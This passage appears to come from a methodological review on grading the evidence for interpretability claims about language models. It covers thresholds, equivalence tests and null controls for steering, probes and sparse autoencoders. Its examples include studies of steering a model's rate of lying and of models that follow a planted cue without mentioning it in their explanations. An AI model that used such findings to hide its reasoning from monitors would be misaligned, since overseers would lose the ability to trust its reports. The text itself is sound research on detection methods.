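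Whether raters agree is much easier to study than whether their ratings are predictive. A team needs only some written-up experiments and two people who grade them separately. Hartling and colleagues recommend that every review report how well its raters agreed. The medical results suggest focusing on numerical cut-offs for each domain, a separate standard for null results, and one stated way of combining the domains. Publishing the domain ratings beside the overall grade would also help, since readers would still have them when the overall grade is disputed.

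High agreement between raters would prove less here than in medicine, however, because two people who check whether steering lowered a model's rate of lying by 20 points will nearly always give the same answer. Their κ would be close to 1 even if passing the test had no bearing on whether the finding held up later. Agreement is informative only for the parts that still need judgment, such as whether "deception" is the right label for a direction. The thresholds are trustworthy only if they predict later results.

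AI researchers can collect such a record faster than doctors can, because repeating a steering experiment on new conversations or another model doesn't require years of recruiting patients. When they assign a grade, they could also record the probability that the effect will stay above its threshold when another team repeats the experiment. They should choose which experiments to repeat at random within each grade. If teams repeat only the findings they already believe, they will have no low-graded results for comparison and won't be able to tell whether the grades predict which findings hold up.

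## Stating the claim and the smallest effect that counts

The claim that a model "represents deception in layer 20" is hard to grade because hardly any result would contradict it. If a probe finds deception there but steering has no effect, a defender can say that the model holds the information without using it. If steering works but the probe fails on new conversations, the defender can attribute the failure to those conversations. Before running an experiment, researchers need to word the claim so that a result could count against it, choose the smallest effect that would matter, and decide what they will conclude if they find no effect.

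### Matching the claim to the method

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about model internals using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". The bottom rung, association, concerns whether two things go together. The middle rung, intervention, concerns whether changing one changes the other. The top rung, counterfactual, concerns whether the outcome in a particular case would have been different if one thing had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. The paper illustrates this with refusal, a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests.

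To test for association, researchers sort prompts by whether the model refuses or complies, and check whether the activations at some layer predict which it will do. If they do, the researchers may claim that a classifier can decode refusal from that layer, but not yet that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might detect some other property of the prompt that both causes the refusal and affects the activations at the layer under study. Joshi and colleagues cite experiments on BERT, an older language model, in which classifiers identified each word's part of speech from the activations with over 97% accuracy. When other researchers removed the information that such classifiers use, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

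In an intervention experiment, researchers overwrite the activation with a chosen value and check whether the refusal rate changes from its usual level. If it does, they can claim that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They cannot claim that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal), or that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, because other parts of the model may be able to produce the same behaviour. Steering has the same limits. A direction that reliably pushes a model towards refusal can be used to control it, but the direction may mix several concepts, and the model may not use it without steering.

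A counterfactual claim concerns a single run. For example, it might state which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that jailbroke it. The claim does not extend to other prompts. To establish it under Pearl's scheme, researchers must infer the hidden factors behind the run, make the change, and work out the result with those factors held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that ordinary patching performs only the second step, because it lacks a model of how the parts interact.

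That seems too strict for claims about raw activations. The network fully specifies how its activations produce its output, so researchers who fix the sampling randomness can rerun the prompt with one activation changed and see what the model would have written. The difficulty remains for claims about concepts, such as "it would have told the truth if it had not intended to deceive", because nobody knows exactly which activations correspond to not intending to deceive.

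The table applies the ladder to the used-car salesman. The methods and wordings come from the codebook that Joshi and colleagues used to audit the language of published papers.

| Rung | Methods | Wording | Claim about the salesman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Probes, records of which features are active, attention maps | "predicts", "is decodable from" | A probe on layer 20 sorts lies from truthful replies in at least 90% of new conversations |
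| Intervention | Steering, ablation, patching, edits to the weights | "causally affects", "is sufficient for" | Subtracting *v* at layer 20 lowers the rate of lying by at least 10 percentage points |
| Counterfactual | Patching tied to a single run, tests of necessity | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit" | In this conversation, the salesman would have admitted the fault if *h* had had its value from the frank run |

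The wordings in the counterfactual row make different kinds of claim. Calling something "the circuit" implies that no other circuit does the same job, which is a separate claim from what would have happened in one conversation. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that uniqueness doesn't depend on a claim's rung. Researchers who want to claim uniqueness have to search for alternative circuits, however many single runs they have explained.

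### A starting grade for each claim

In GRADE, the starting level depends on whether the study design suits the question, which is why the same breakfast-cereal studies started at high for one question and low for another. Joshi and colleagues don't propose grades, but their ladder could also be used to set the starting level. Evidence would start at high if the method is on the same rung as the claim, at low if it is one rung below, and at very low if it is two below. Evidence from a probe would start at high for the claim "layer 20 predicts lying" and at low for "changing layer 20 changes lying".

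Starting at low is more lenient than the ladder, under which a probe can't support a causal claim at all. Medicine has a good reason for leniency, since researchers can't randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years. Researchers with access to a model's weights can usually run the intervention in an afternoon, so a scheme could reasonably require them to run it or reword the claim. The low starting grade would then be only for closed models, where outsiders can't intervene.

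A method from a higher rung also isn't automatically good evidence for a claim on a lower one. For example, a steering experiment may show that a direction controls lying without showing how often a monitor based on that direction would miss a lie, which a team building the monitor needs to know.

A testable version of the layer 20 claim might be: "In this version of the model, subtracting *v* at layer 20, at a strength fixed beforehand, lowers by at least 10 percentage points the share of new sales conversations in which the salesman denies a fault he knows about." A drop of two points would contradict it. The claim should also state which examples the researchers used to find *v*, because the honest and dishonest examples may differ in other ways too, as they did when salesmen told the lies and librarians told the truths.

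### What the certainty is about

The claim now contains a number, and a GRADE rating also requires one as its threshold. Until 2017 the GRADE working group described certainty as confidence in the estimate itself, which is awkward because an estimate is almost never exactly right. *GRADE Certainty Ratings* (Hultcrantz, Schünemann and colleagues, 2025) keeps the threshold definition that replaced this. It drops the labels for how much context reviewers had considered in choosing the threshold, because the labels confused people, and reviewers now just name the threshold or range.

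Reviewers can set the threshold at zero or at the smallest effect that people would consider important. Zeng, Hultcrantz and colleagues (2025), in *Rating certainty when the target threshold is the null*, note that reviewers often choose zero because it requires fewer value judgments. In AI experiments zero is usually a poor choice, because almost any change to an activation shifts the output probabilities a little, and with enough runs the shift becomes statistically significant. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) make the same point in *JudgeSense*, which is about whether a language model judging other texts changes its verdict when its instructions are reworded. If two wordings produce different answer probabilities at all, rewording must reduce agreement at least a little. The hypothesis of exactly zero effect is therefore false before anyone collects data, and rejecting it mostly shows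 that the study was large.

Using zero as the threshold also causes problems when the estimate is close to zero. Zeng and colleagues discuss 17 trials of corticosteroids in 4,243 patients with sepsis, which gave an estimate of 3 more stomach or bowel bleeds per 1,000 patients (interval 5 fewer to 13 more). Reviewers rating their certainty that the drugs cause bleeding would mark the evidence down because the interval crosses zero, though the data mostly suggest that the drugs make little difference. Zeng and colleagues recommend rating certainty that the drugs have little or no effect instead. If the reviewers consider even 13 extra bleeds per 1,000 unimportant, they then need not mark the evidence down for imprecision.

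An estimate near zero can still be imprecise. Seven trials of a lower blood pressure target, with 9,595 patients, estimated no difference in deaths, with an interval from 10 fewer to 10 more per 1,000. If 5 deaths per 1,000 is the smallest important difference, the interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, and reviewers should lower the certainty rating by one or two levels.

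In the bleeding example, reviewers decide whether 13 bleeds matter after they have seen the result. Zeng and colleagues let reviewers choose whether to specify the threshold earlier. A predeclared rule must fix the threshold in advance, but it can still let the team switch between claims. The team writes down two claims beforehand, that the effect exceeds the threshold and that it is too small to matter, and states which intervals would support each.

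### Justifying the number

The 20 percentage points in the earlier steering example were arbitrary. A team can derive a better number from the decision it faces. Suppose steering makes 20 in every 100 replies too vague to use, and the team considers a lie twice as bad as a useless reply. Steering then breaks even if it prevents 10 lies per 100 replies, so the threshold is 10 points. Because the two-to-one ratio is stated, readers who disagree with it can substitute their own. *GRADE Guidance* (2025) covers such decision thresholds in medicine, and one of its approaches is to survey decision makers about the threshold they would assign to each outcome.

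When researchers measure log probabilities instead of behaviour, a threshold of one unit can correspond to very different changes in what the model does. Let *g* be the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no". If the model must answer one or the other, the chance of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)). Adding 1 to *g* raises that chance from 50% to 73% if *g* starts at 0, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% if it starts at 4. It is safer to set the threshold on the rate of lying and treat the log probabilities as supporting detail.

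Steering strength is a dose the team chooses, so it needs no smallest important value. The team does have to fix the strength, or the rule for choosing it, in advance, because anyone who tries twenty strengths and reports the best will tend to overstate the effect. The smallest effect that counts should be a change in behaviour, not a distance inside the model. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) patched activations between matched prompts to learn which moral information a model uses when it refuses. The tested direction along which activations varied most carried over about 1% of the full patch's effect on refusal and 5% of its effect on the model's moral judgment. These estimates come from 23 pairs of prompts and are reported without intervals, but a threshold based on variance would have singled out a direction that had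 little effect on either.

Sometimes no decision determines the threshold, so researchers base it on a benchmark that readers can recognise. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) treats differences below 5 points as negligible because the gap between the groups of models it compares is 30 to 48 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) sets the threshold at 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality, which is about 0.2 standard deviations and less than the usual disagreement between human raters.

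A threshold based on measurement noise is harder to defend. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compares two kinds of probe and treats them as equivalent if their correlation scores differ by no more than 0.03, which is twice the tolerance it found for differences among the best layers. This threshold reflects the smallest difference the measurement can detect, which may have little to do with the smallest difference that matters. It also creates a bad incentive, because a noisier instrument would raise the threshold and make it easier to conclude that there is "no important difference".

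The choice of margin can determine the verdict. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tests whether ten pairs of model designs predict text equally well. Five pairs are equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in prediction loss, and all ten are with a margin of 0.03. Publishing results at several margins, as three of these papers do, lets readers apply their own, but the predeclared rule must still specify which margin sets the grade.

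### What finding nothing will mean

Researchers often report "no effect" when a result is not statistically significant. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, a review of a decade of statistical reform, stress that such a study may simply have been too small. A significant result can also leave open whether the effect is large enough to matter. In their running example, a school district decides that a reading app must produce a gain of at least 0.2 standard deviations to justify its cost, then tests it on 100 pupils and compares them with 100 others. The result is significant (*p* = 0.034), but the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.58, so the gain could be well below the threshold or well above it.

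The minimum detectable effect, calculated before a study runs, is the smallest true effect the study is likely to detect. It is usually 2.8 times the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors from zero for the estimate to be significant 80% of the time.

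Turning the formula around gives the sample size. Suppose the salesman lies in 30% of conversations and the team wants to detect a fall to 20%. With separate conversations in the steered and unsteered groups, each group needs

*n* = 2.8² × (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.1² ≈ 290.

With 100 conversations in each group, the smallest fall in the lying rate that the team could reliably detect is about 16 percentage points. It could detect a smaller fall by running every conversation both with and without steering. If steering turns lies into truths in 12% of conversations and truths into lies in 2%, the lying rate falls by 10 points, and about 100 conversations, each run twice, are enough to detect that.

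These numbers are for detecting *some* effect when the true effect is 10 points. Showing that the effect *exceeds* 10 points takes more conversations. If the true fall is exactly 10, the estimate will be below 10 about half the time, however many conversations the team runs. If the true fall is 15, each group needs about 835 conversations for an 80% chance that a one-sided test at the 5% level will rule out a fall of 10 or less. Teams that write "at least 10 points" into a rule and plan for 290 conversations will often fail to confirm effects that meet it.

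Researchers use an equivalence test to show that an effect is negligible. They assume that the effect is at least as large as the threshold in one direction or the other, and try to reject both possibilities with two one-sided tests. To do this, they compute a 90% confidence interval and check that all of it lies between minus and plus the threshold. If steering has no effect and the rate of lying is 30%, the team needs about 360 conversations per group for an 80% chance of showing that the effect is smaller than 10 percentage points. The raters in Hartling's study lacked a separate sample-size rule of this kind for null results.

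With a threshold of 10 points and separate groups, the possible conclusions look like this:

| Conversations per group | Lying without and with steering | Reduction in points (90% interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30%, 26% | 4 (−6.4 to 14.4) | Inconclusive |
| 1,000 | 30%, 28% | 2 (−1.3 to 5.3) | Negligible |
| 5,000 | 30%, 27% | 3 (1.5 to 4.5) | Real but negligible |
| 1,000 | 30%, 18% | 12 (8.9 to 15.1) | Real, but perhaps below the threshold |
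| 1,000 | 30%, 16% | 14 (10.9 to 17.1) | Above the threshold |

The first two results are both "not significant", but only the second is evidence that steering makes no important difference. A team can include this table in its predeclared rule, changing only the threshold.

Some researchers set no threshold and report the narrowest band that the data support. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this, and notes that such a band rules out larger effects but doesn't show equivalence, because nobody decided beforehand what would be negligible. One of its estimates is −0.088 standard deviations, and the data exclude effects of 0.174 or more. This is a useful null result for a reader who cares only about effects above 0.2, but it is inconclusive for one who cares about 0.1.

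Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, reports a much tighter bound. He altered the internal computation of eight open models and asked them whether anything had changed. The score was the probability that an altered run gets a stronger "yes" than an unaltered one, so 50% is guessing. Over 11,216 paired trials it was 50.07%, and the test excluded any advantage of 0.15 percentage points or more. Ferrara also took the margin from the data, but this makes little difference here because hardly anyone would call 0.15 points important. The scope of the result matters more, because the trials came from only two of the models. One of them gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, which helps to make the interval narrow. That model's stated confidence did distinguish altered from unaltered runs, with a score of 64.7%, so the null result applies only to the yes-or-no answers.

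### Null results from weak or broken instruments

A narrow interval doesn't support a null result if the procedure couldn't have detected the effect. Ferrara trained a version of one model to report such changes, and it passed the same test almost perfectly, which showed that the test could register a correct report. He also showed that the two main models had something to report, since probes could find the alteration in their activations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A null result should not start at high certainty without a check of this kind.

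Reblitz-Richardson's paper collects six measurement failures from one research programme on refusal and moral judgment in four open models. Each first looked like a finding. One test measured how far a direction lay within a set of directions for moral content. In one model, at the last position before the answer, directions known to be moral scored 0.40 to 0.47, while random directions could score as high as 0.557. A low score for refusal at that position would have suggested that refusal has nothing to do with morality, but the test couldn't distinguish even known moral directions from random ones there.

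In another case, he wrote the start of a model's reasoning himself, including excuses for a harmful request, to test whether the model would stop refusing. It complied in none of seven cases, which could mean that its decision was already fixed, but is also compatible with a true compliance rate of up to roughly 43%. When he used excuses of increasing strength, the strongest made the model comply in six of ten cases, and in five of ten when he repeated the test.

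His rule is that "a null without an MDE has no teeth", where MDE means the minimum detectable effect. He recommends calculating it from saved data before paying for a larger run. One model in the programme already refused between 83% and 100% of the test prompts, so its refusals had little room to increase. The calculation showed that no feasible number of extra prompts would settle the question. The advice is sensible, but he demonstrated each failure on only one or two models, and nobody knows how many other failures the programme missed.

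*JudgeSense* shows how common weak nulls can be. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on four tasks, comparing how often each judge agreed with itself when a prompt was reworded and when the identical prompt was repeated. A judge that often disagrees with itself on identical prompts has less agreement to lose when the wording changes, so noise makes it look insensitive to wording. When they ran one judge through agent software instead of calling it directly, its self-agreement on rating the coherence of summaries fell from 0.998 to 0.684, and the measured drop in agreement from rewording shrank from 0.206 to 0.124. They therefore did not interpret results where self-agreement was below 0.90, which left 87 combinations of judge and task.

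In 36 of the 87, the estimated effect was smaller than the minimum detectable effect, and Bellibatlu and colleagues call these "uninformative rather than null". They had learned this from an earlier version of the study, in which they used three judges from one company and reported that rewording made no difference to judgments of factual accuracy. With 24 judges, the average loss was 0.057, nearly three times their threshold of 0.02, and they withdrew the claim.

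But their label is too harsh for some of the 36. They found statistically significant effects in 68 of the 87 combinations, so at least 17 must be both significant and "uninformative". The label also covers a judge whose estimate on one task was 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.014 to 0.018. The whole interval lies within 0.02 of zero, so the equivalence test shows that the effect is negligible. The minimum detectable effect is the right measure for planning a study, but once the data are collected, the interval better shows what they support.

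Bellibatlu and colleagues also disclose that they chose the 0.02 threshold after seeing the first judge's results. This matters more for results close to the threshold. The average loss for coherence was 0.181, which would pass any threshold they might plausibly have chosen. For judging which of two passages is more relevant to a query, the loss was 0.034, and once they allowed for similarities between judges from the same company, they could not establish that it exceeded 0.02. They might have reached a different verdict on that task with a threshold of 0.01.

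## Testing the effect against null controls and for specificity

Suppose that steering lowers the salesman's rate of lying from 30% to 16%. This 14-point drop exceeds the 10-point threshold, but it may have nothing to do with deception. Training fitted the model's later layers to the activations that its earlier layers normally produce, so a push in almost any direction changes the output, and a salesman whose replies have become slightly confused may deny fewer faults. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured how much of an effect can arise this way. They steered Qwen3-14B, an open language model, away from agreeing with users' mistakes, and compared the result with those from 320 random directions that disturbed unrelated text to the same degree. On average, the random directions produced 26.5% of the effect.

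A claim that a direction controls deception needs a null control, a comparison run through the same procedure with the thing under test removed. It also needs a definition of "specific", because researchers use the word for two different properties.

### Two kinds of specificity

An effect can be specific because it depends on the variable named in the claim, or because it leaves the model's other behaviour unchanged. It can have either property without the other. A direction that makes the salesman answer "yes" to any question about faults would lower his rate of lying and leave his arithmetic intact, but the effect wouldn't depend on honesty. A direction that does control lying might also ruin his arithmetic.

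To measure dependence on the named variable, Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, divides the size of the null control's effect by the size of the target's effect:

*R* = |null effect| / |target effect|.

The claim passes if the upper end of the 95% interval for *R* is below 0.50. This means the data must rule out the possibility that a direction without the variable reproduces at least half the effect. The one-half threshold is a convention, but it is easy to understand.

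Passing this rule takes a lot of data. If the real direction lowers the lying rate from 30% to 16% and a random one lowers it to 26%, *R* is 4/14, or 0.29. With 1,000 separate conversations in each condition, the upper end of the interval is about 0.53, so the claim narrowly fails. With 2,000, the upper end is about 0.46, and the claim passes.

A low *R* shows that the direction differs from the null control, but researchers may still have labelled it wrongly. Luo and colleagues therefore tested their directions on 64 facts, each with one user who stated it wrongly and one who stated it correctly. They used two models and two scoring methods. In all four combinations, steering made the models favour the truth more when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also made the models favour the truth less when the user was right, which suggests that the direction may encourage them to contradict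 the user. The equivalent test for the salesman is to give him a car with no faults and check whether steering makes him admit to one anyway.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) limits how much general ability a model may lose as a side effect of steering. Raj steered four open models up and down on seven behaviours, such as refusal and flattery, for a total of 56 combinations. On each of three general tests of knowledge and reasoning, the lower end of the 95% interval for the change in accuracy must not show a loss greater than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. Raj chose the steering strength on one set of questions and checked it on another. With the 3-point limit, 40 of 55 interventions kept both their intended effect and the required accuracy. With the 1-point limit, only nine of 24 did, and in the other 32 combinations no useful strength met the limit on the first set.

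Some of those failures probably occurred because the tests had too few questions. Two of the tests had 1,500 questions each. If steering corrects 3% of the answers in a test of that size and makes another 3% wrong, the true loss is zero, but the interval still includes losses of more than 1 point. A team that wants a 1-point limit has to plan a larger test.

The rule also covers only the abilities on its list. Under the 3-point limit, accuracy on school mathematics problems, which Raj had left off the list, fell by 10.2 points on average. The test had only 64 problems, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations, but the average is large enough to worry anyone planning to deploy the steered model. The list should include the abilities the model will need in use. For the salesman, these might be quoting prices correctly and refusing to help with fraud, with a tolerance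 for each.

### Null controls from weak to strict

The weakest control is a random direction of the same length as the real one. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so beating it shows only that the direction matters at all. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared the real steering direction with five random ones. The real direction's advantage was about 5 on a standardised scale with the original answer labels, but about zero with reversed labels. A team that tested only the original labels would have found that the real direction convincingly beat the control, and missed how much the result depended on the form of the answers.

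A stricter control is a random direction chosen to match how the activations vary. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, and an ordinary random direction mostly points where they hardly vary. Researchers can instead draw directions from the few axes along which the activations vary most, or from a distribution that varies in the same pattern as the activations.

Scrambled labels are an even stricter control. The team takes its pairs of lying and truthful conversations, flips a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap its labels, and computes the average difference as before. The resulting direction comes from the same data and procedure, but the labels no longer indicate which conversations contain lies.

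Luo and colleagues ran all three controls on the same steering effect, which measured 4.23 on their scale. They adjusted every direction to cause the same disturbance on unrelated prompts, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-word probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Matching length alone doesn't ensure this, because vectors of the same length can disrupt the model a great deal or hardly at all, depending on their direction.

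| Null control | Effect exceeded by 5% of null directions | Null directions that matched or beat the real effect | Typical overlap with the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.01 |
| Direction within the activations' eight main axes | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.34 |
| Scrambled labels | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.58 |

The real direction passed against the first two controls but failed against scrambled labels (*p* = 0.016, above the predeclared limit of 0.01). It may have failed because some scrambled directions were close copies of the direction they were supposed to test. The last column gives the standard deviation of the cosine between null and real directions, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. A quarter of the scrambled directions had a cosine above 0.5, and the four that beat the real effect had cosines between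 0.80 and 0.93.

More data doesn't cure this. Let *d*ᵢ be the difference between the activations in pair *i*, and *u* the unit arrow along the average difference. After scrambling, the part of the new direction that lies along *u* has a typical size of rms(*d*ᵢ·*u*)/√*n*, where rms is the root mean square over the *n* pairs. The new direction's whole length is about rms(‖*d*ᵢ‖)/√*n*. Dividing one by the other cancels √*n*, so the typical cosine is

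*A* = rms(*d*ᵢ·*u*) / rms(‖*d*ᵢ‖),

however many pairs there are. In this experiment the formula gives 0.61, close to the measured 0.58. Failing against scrambled labels can therefore mean that the effect is an artefact of the procedure, or that the null directions still contain much of the variable. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing *A* and the distribution of cosines alongside the result, which requires no further runs of the model.

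How researchers summarise the null directions matters too. Raj also used scrambled labels, and the null effects averaged close to zero, against 0.124 for the real directions. But scrambled directions point backwards about as often as forwards, so their effects largely cancel in an average even if many are individually strong. Comparing the real effect with the top few per cent of null effects is a stricter test. Raj also reports that comparison, but drew only 20 null directions per control, too few for a precise cut-off.

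Luo and colleagues also tried their full procedure on a direction that makes a model continue English text in French, to check that something could pass their control. The direction passed in both models they tested.

### Randomised networks and the dead salmon

The last control replaces the model with one that has the same architecture but random weights. It is the strictest test of a claim that training created what a probe or sparse autoencoder has found. It doesn't suit steering experiments, because a random network writes gibberish and so has no measurable rate of lying that steering could reduce.

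Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, take the idea from a well-known neuroscience experiment. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of its brain that responded to the emotions shown, because it tested a great many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues argue that methods for studying model internals produce similar findings in networks that have learned nothing, and they propose a simple test. The team applies its whole method to *B* randomised networks, counts how many score at least as well as the trained one, and calculates

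*p* = (1 + count) / (*B* + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or 0.048.

One experiment compared probes on the trained BERT model with probes on 100 random versions of it. At every layer, probes on the trained model could tell positive from negative film reviews far better than guessing, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random versions. For parts of speech, it could do so only at the middle layers. This is because a random network still passes on information about which words are in the text, and words such as "awful" reveal the sentiment on their own. In a similar experiment on place names, a probe could recover much of a place's location from a model's raw word representations (*R*² of about 0.45, where 1 is perfect), before any layer had processed them.

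A random network therefore still carries information about its input, so a probe on the trained model should be judged by how much it improves on a probe on the random network. If a probe for lying sorts 95% of the salesman's replies correctly and a probe on a random network sorts 93%, most of the first probe's accuracy comes from the words of the conversation.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. A language model then wrote a description of each feature, and they scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. The scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped in the largest model but were more clearly separated in the smallest.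 When they fed the trained model random noise in place of words, the scores fell to nearly chance, so the scores did depend on the model's input.

The networks did differ in how many words each feature responded to. Features from randomised networks tended to be active on one word or a few, while those from trained networks covered a wider range of words in the later layers. A description such as "the word *gearbox*" can be accurate and earn a high score without revealing anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues accept that some features reflect learned computation, and conclude only that a high average score can't show which ones do. They also mention earlier work on chess in which autoencoders recovered far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. The problem may therefore be worse for language, where single words carry much of the meaning.

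*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the weakness extends to other measures. The researchers kept the trained language model but fixed part of the autoencoder at, or close to, its random starting values. These partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's behaviour. The remaining parts still learned from real activations, so the result doesn't show that the features are meaningless. But a score that barely falls when part of the autoencoder is random is weak evidence that the rest has learned meaningful features. In artificial data where the true features were known, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of them while reproducing about 71% of the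 variation.

### A study with predeclared rules for specificity

Eftekharizadeh applied such controls to test whether a model, when explaining its answer, draws on whatever caused that answer. Small open models answered multiple-choice questions, each preceded by the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. Over 2,116 questions, this cue raised the rate of answering X by 64 to 68 percentage points in the three main models. When asked why they had chosen X, the models mentioned the expert in 0.4% to 6.4% of their explanations. The models might still have used the cue internally without mentioning it.

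In an early attempt, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the output by 0.194, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the cue itself. Control activations, from a run whose cue named a different option, moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, partly because the two runs' words were misaligned. With the alignment corrected, the difference between the two sources was −0.002 (interval −0.041 to 0.022).

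For each pair of options, the main test used a direction fitted to the difference between activations when the cue named one option and when it named the other. On new questions, these directions accounted for 94% to 97% of that difference. Eftekharizadeh then edited the activation, either erasing the part along the direction or replacing it with its value under the other cue, and measured how far the probabilities for the explanation's first word moved towards those under the other cue. The two null controls were a direction fitted with scrambled option labels and a random direction that matched the activations' pattern of variation.

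The questions were divided by a hash (a fixed scrambling of each question's identifier) into 202 for development, 298 for selection and 1,616 for the test. Eftekharizadeh built the method and chose the layer on the development questions, checked and froze the design on the selection questions, and analysed a sample of 200 to 500 test questions once per model. The software blocked repeats of a finished test run. The separation mattered in a fourth model, where the interval for the effect of erasing the cue direction excluded zero on the selection questions, but on the test questions the estimate changed sign and its interval included zero.

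The analyst applies the rules in a fixed order, first checking that the data are complete and then whether the interval for the cue direction's own effect excludes zero. If it doesn't, *R* has a denominator close to zero and can take almost any value. In one model it came out between 23 and 124, which can't be interpreted. If the interval does exclude zero, the upper bound of *R* must be below 0.50, and the interval for the null effect must lie within ±0.10 on the scale where changing the cue counts as 1. All three conditions must hold, and success with erasure can't make up for failure with replacement.

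The effects below are percentages of the effect of changing the cue, so the ±0.10 band corresponds to ±10%.

| Model | Erasing (95% interval) | Replacing (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00 (−0.29 to 0.30) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.03) | No detectable effect |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 (−0.01 to 0.01) | 0.012 (0.001 to 0.022) | Tiny effect, fails on *R* |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 (0.22 to 0.35) | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) | Scrambled labels reproduce 61% to 76% |
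| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.06 (−0.13 to 0.01) | 0.047 (0.020 to 0.075) | Passes on replacing |

The Llama-3.2-3B results show what the scrambled-label control adds. This model had the largest effect in the study, and the effect exceeded that of the geometry-matched direction in all three repetitions, each with new null directions. A team that used only the geometry-matched control could have reported that the explanation depends on the cue. But the scrambled-label direction, with edits of similar size, reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

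However, that share may make the effect look less specific to the cue than it is. The scrambled fit still combines real differences between activations for different options, so its directions may overlap with the ones that encode the cue, as Luo and colleagues found in their experiment. Erasing a direction removes the same component regardless of the direction's sign, so the overlap wouldn't cancel out over many draws. Eftekharizadeh's audits compared the sizes of the edits and the mix of option pairs, but not this overlap. The result justifies withholding the claim, but it doesn't show that the effect is an artefact.

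The failures also don't show that explanations ignore the cue, and Eftekharizadeh concludes only that its use is "not established". The edited layer was the second or third, close to the input words, chosen because the cue was easiest to read there. The cue sentence was also still in the prompt, where later layers could read it directly, so editing a single position might not have affected the main route from the cue to the explanation.

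### The model that passed

Llama-3.2-1B met every condition when Eftekharizadeh replaced the cue component. *R* was between 0.16 and 0.23 against scrambled labels and no more than 0.04 against the geometry-matched direction, with upper bounds below 0.50 in all three repetitions. The repetitions drew new null directions but reused the same cue effect, so they are three checks of one finding.

An audit of the edits then showed that the cue direction may have had more effect simply because its edits were larger. All the directions had length 1, but replacing along a direction changes an activation only by as much as the two runs differ along it. The cue direction was fitted to that difference, so replacing along it makes a large edit, while replacing along most other directions makes a small one. Edits along the scrambled-label directions were only 36% to 39% as large as those along the cue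 direction, and edits along the geometry-matched directions were only 8% to 9% as large.

If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, scaling up the scrambled-label edits to match would raise *R* to roughly 0.4 to 0.65. Its upper bound would then probably exceed 0.50, and the model would fail. Eftekharizadeh did not rescale the results or change the verdict, and reported the pass together with the audit. Readers who saw only the word "passes" would be misled, but keeping the verdict is right for a predeclared rule, because a team that corrects only unwelcome results could get any verdict it liked.

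Another problem is that the rule only requires the effect to differ from zero and sets no minimum size. This effect is 0.047% of the effect of changing the cue, far inside the ±10% band that the same study treats as practically zero for the null controls. The band was also too wide to be a useful test. It is about 35 times the largest cue effect in the study, and every null effect in every model fell inside it.

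The rule also has two smaller gaps. First, the written conditions don't state that a claim must pass against both the geometry-matched control and the scrambled labels. In one repetition on Llama-3.2-3B, the cue direction satisfied all three conditions against the geometry-matched control, though the model still fails overall because of the scrambled labels. Second, *R* ignores signs, so a null direction that moves the output the opposite way counts as reproducing the effect.

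A team could close most of these gaps before its next experiment. It could require the real and null edits to disturb the model by similar amounts, as Luo and colleagues did by accepting only directions whose KL divergence on unrelated text was between 0.09 and 0.11. It could also set a minimum effect on the target and name every control that the real edit's effect must exceed.

None of this would rule out the other explanation that Eftekharizadeh identifies, that the model may have responded to the expert's disagreement with the answer and not to the option named. The answer under discussion was always X, so changing the cue from X to another option also changed the expert from agreeing to disagreeing. No threshold can separate these two effects, because the option and the expert's agreement changed together in every question. Separating them needs a different experiment, such as one that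 compares two cues naming different options that both contradict the answer.

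## Checking that the finding survives other analyses and other models

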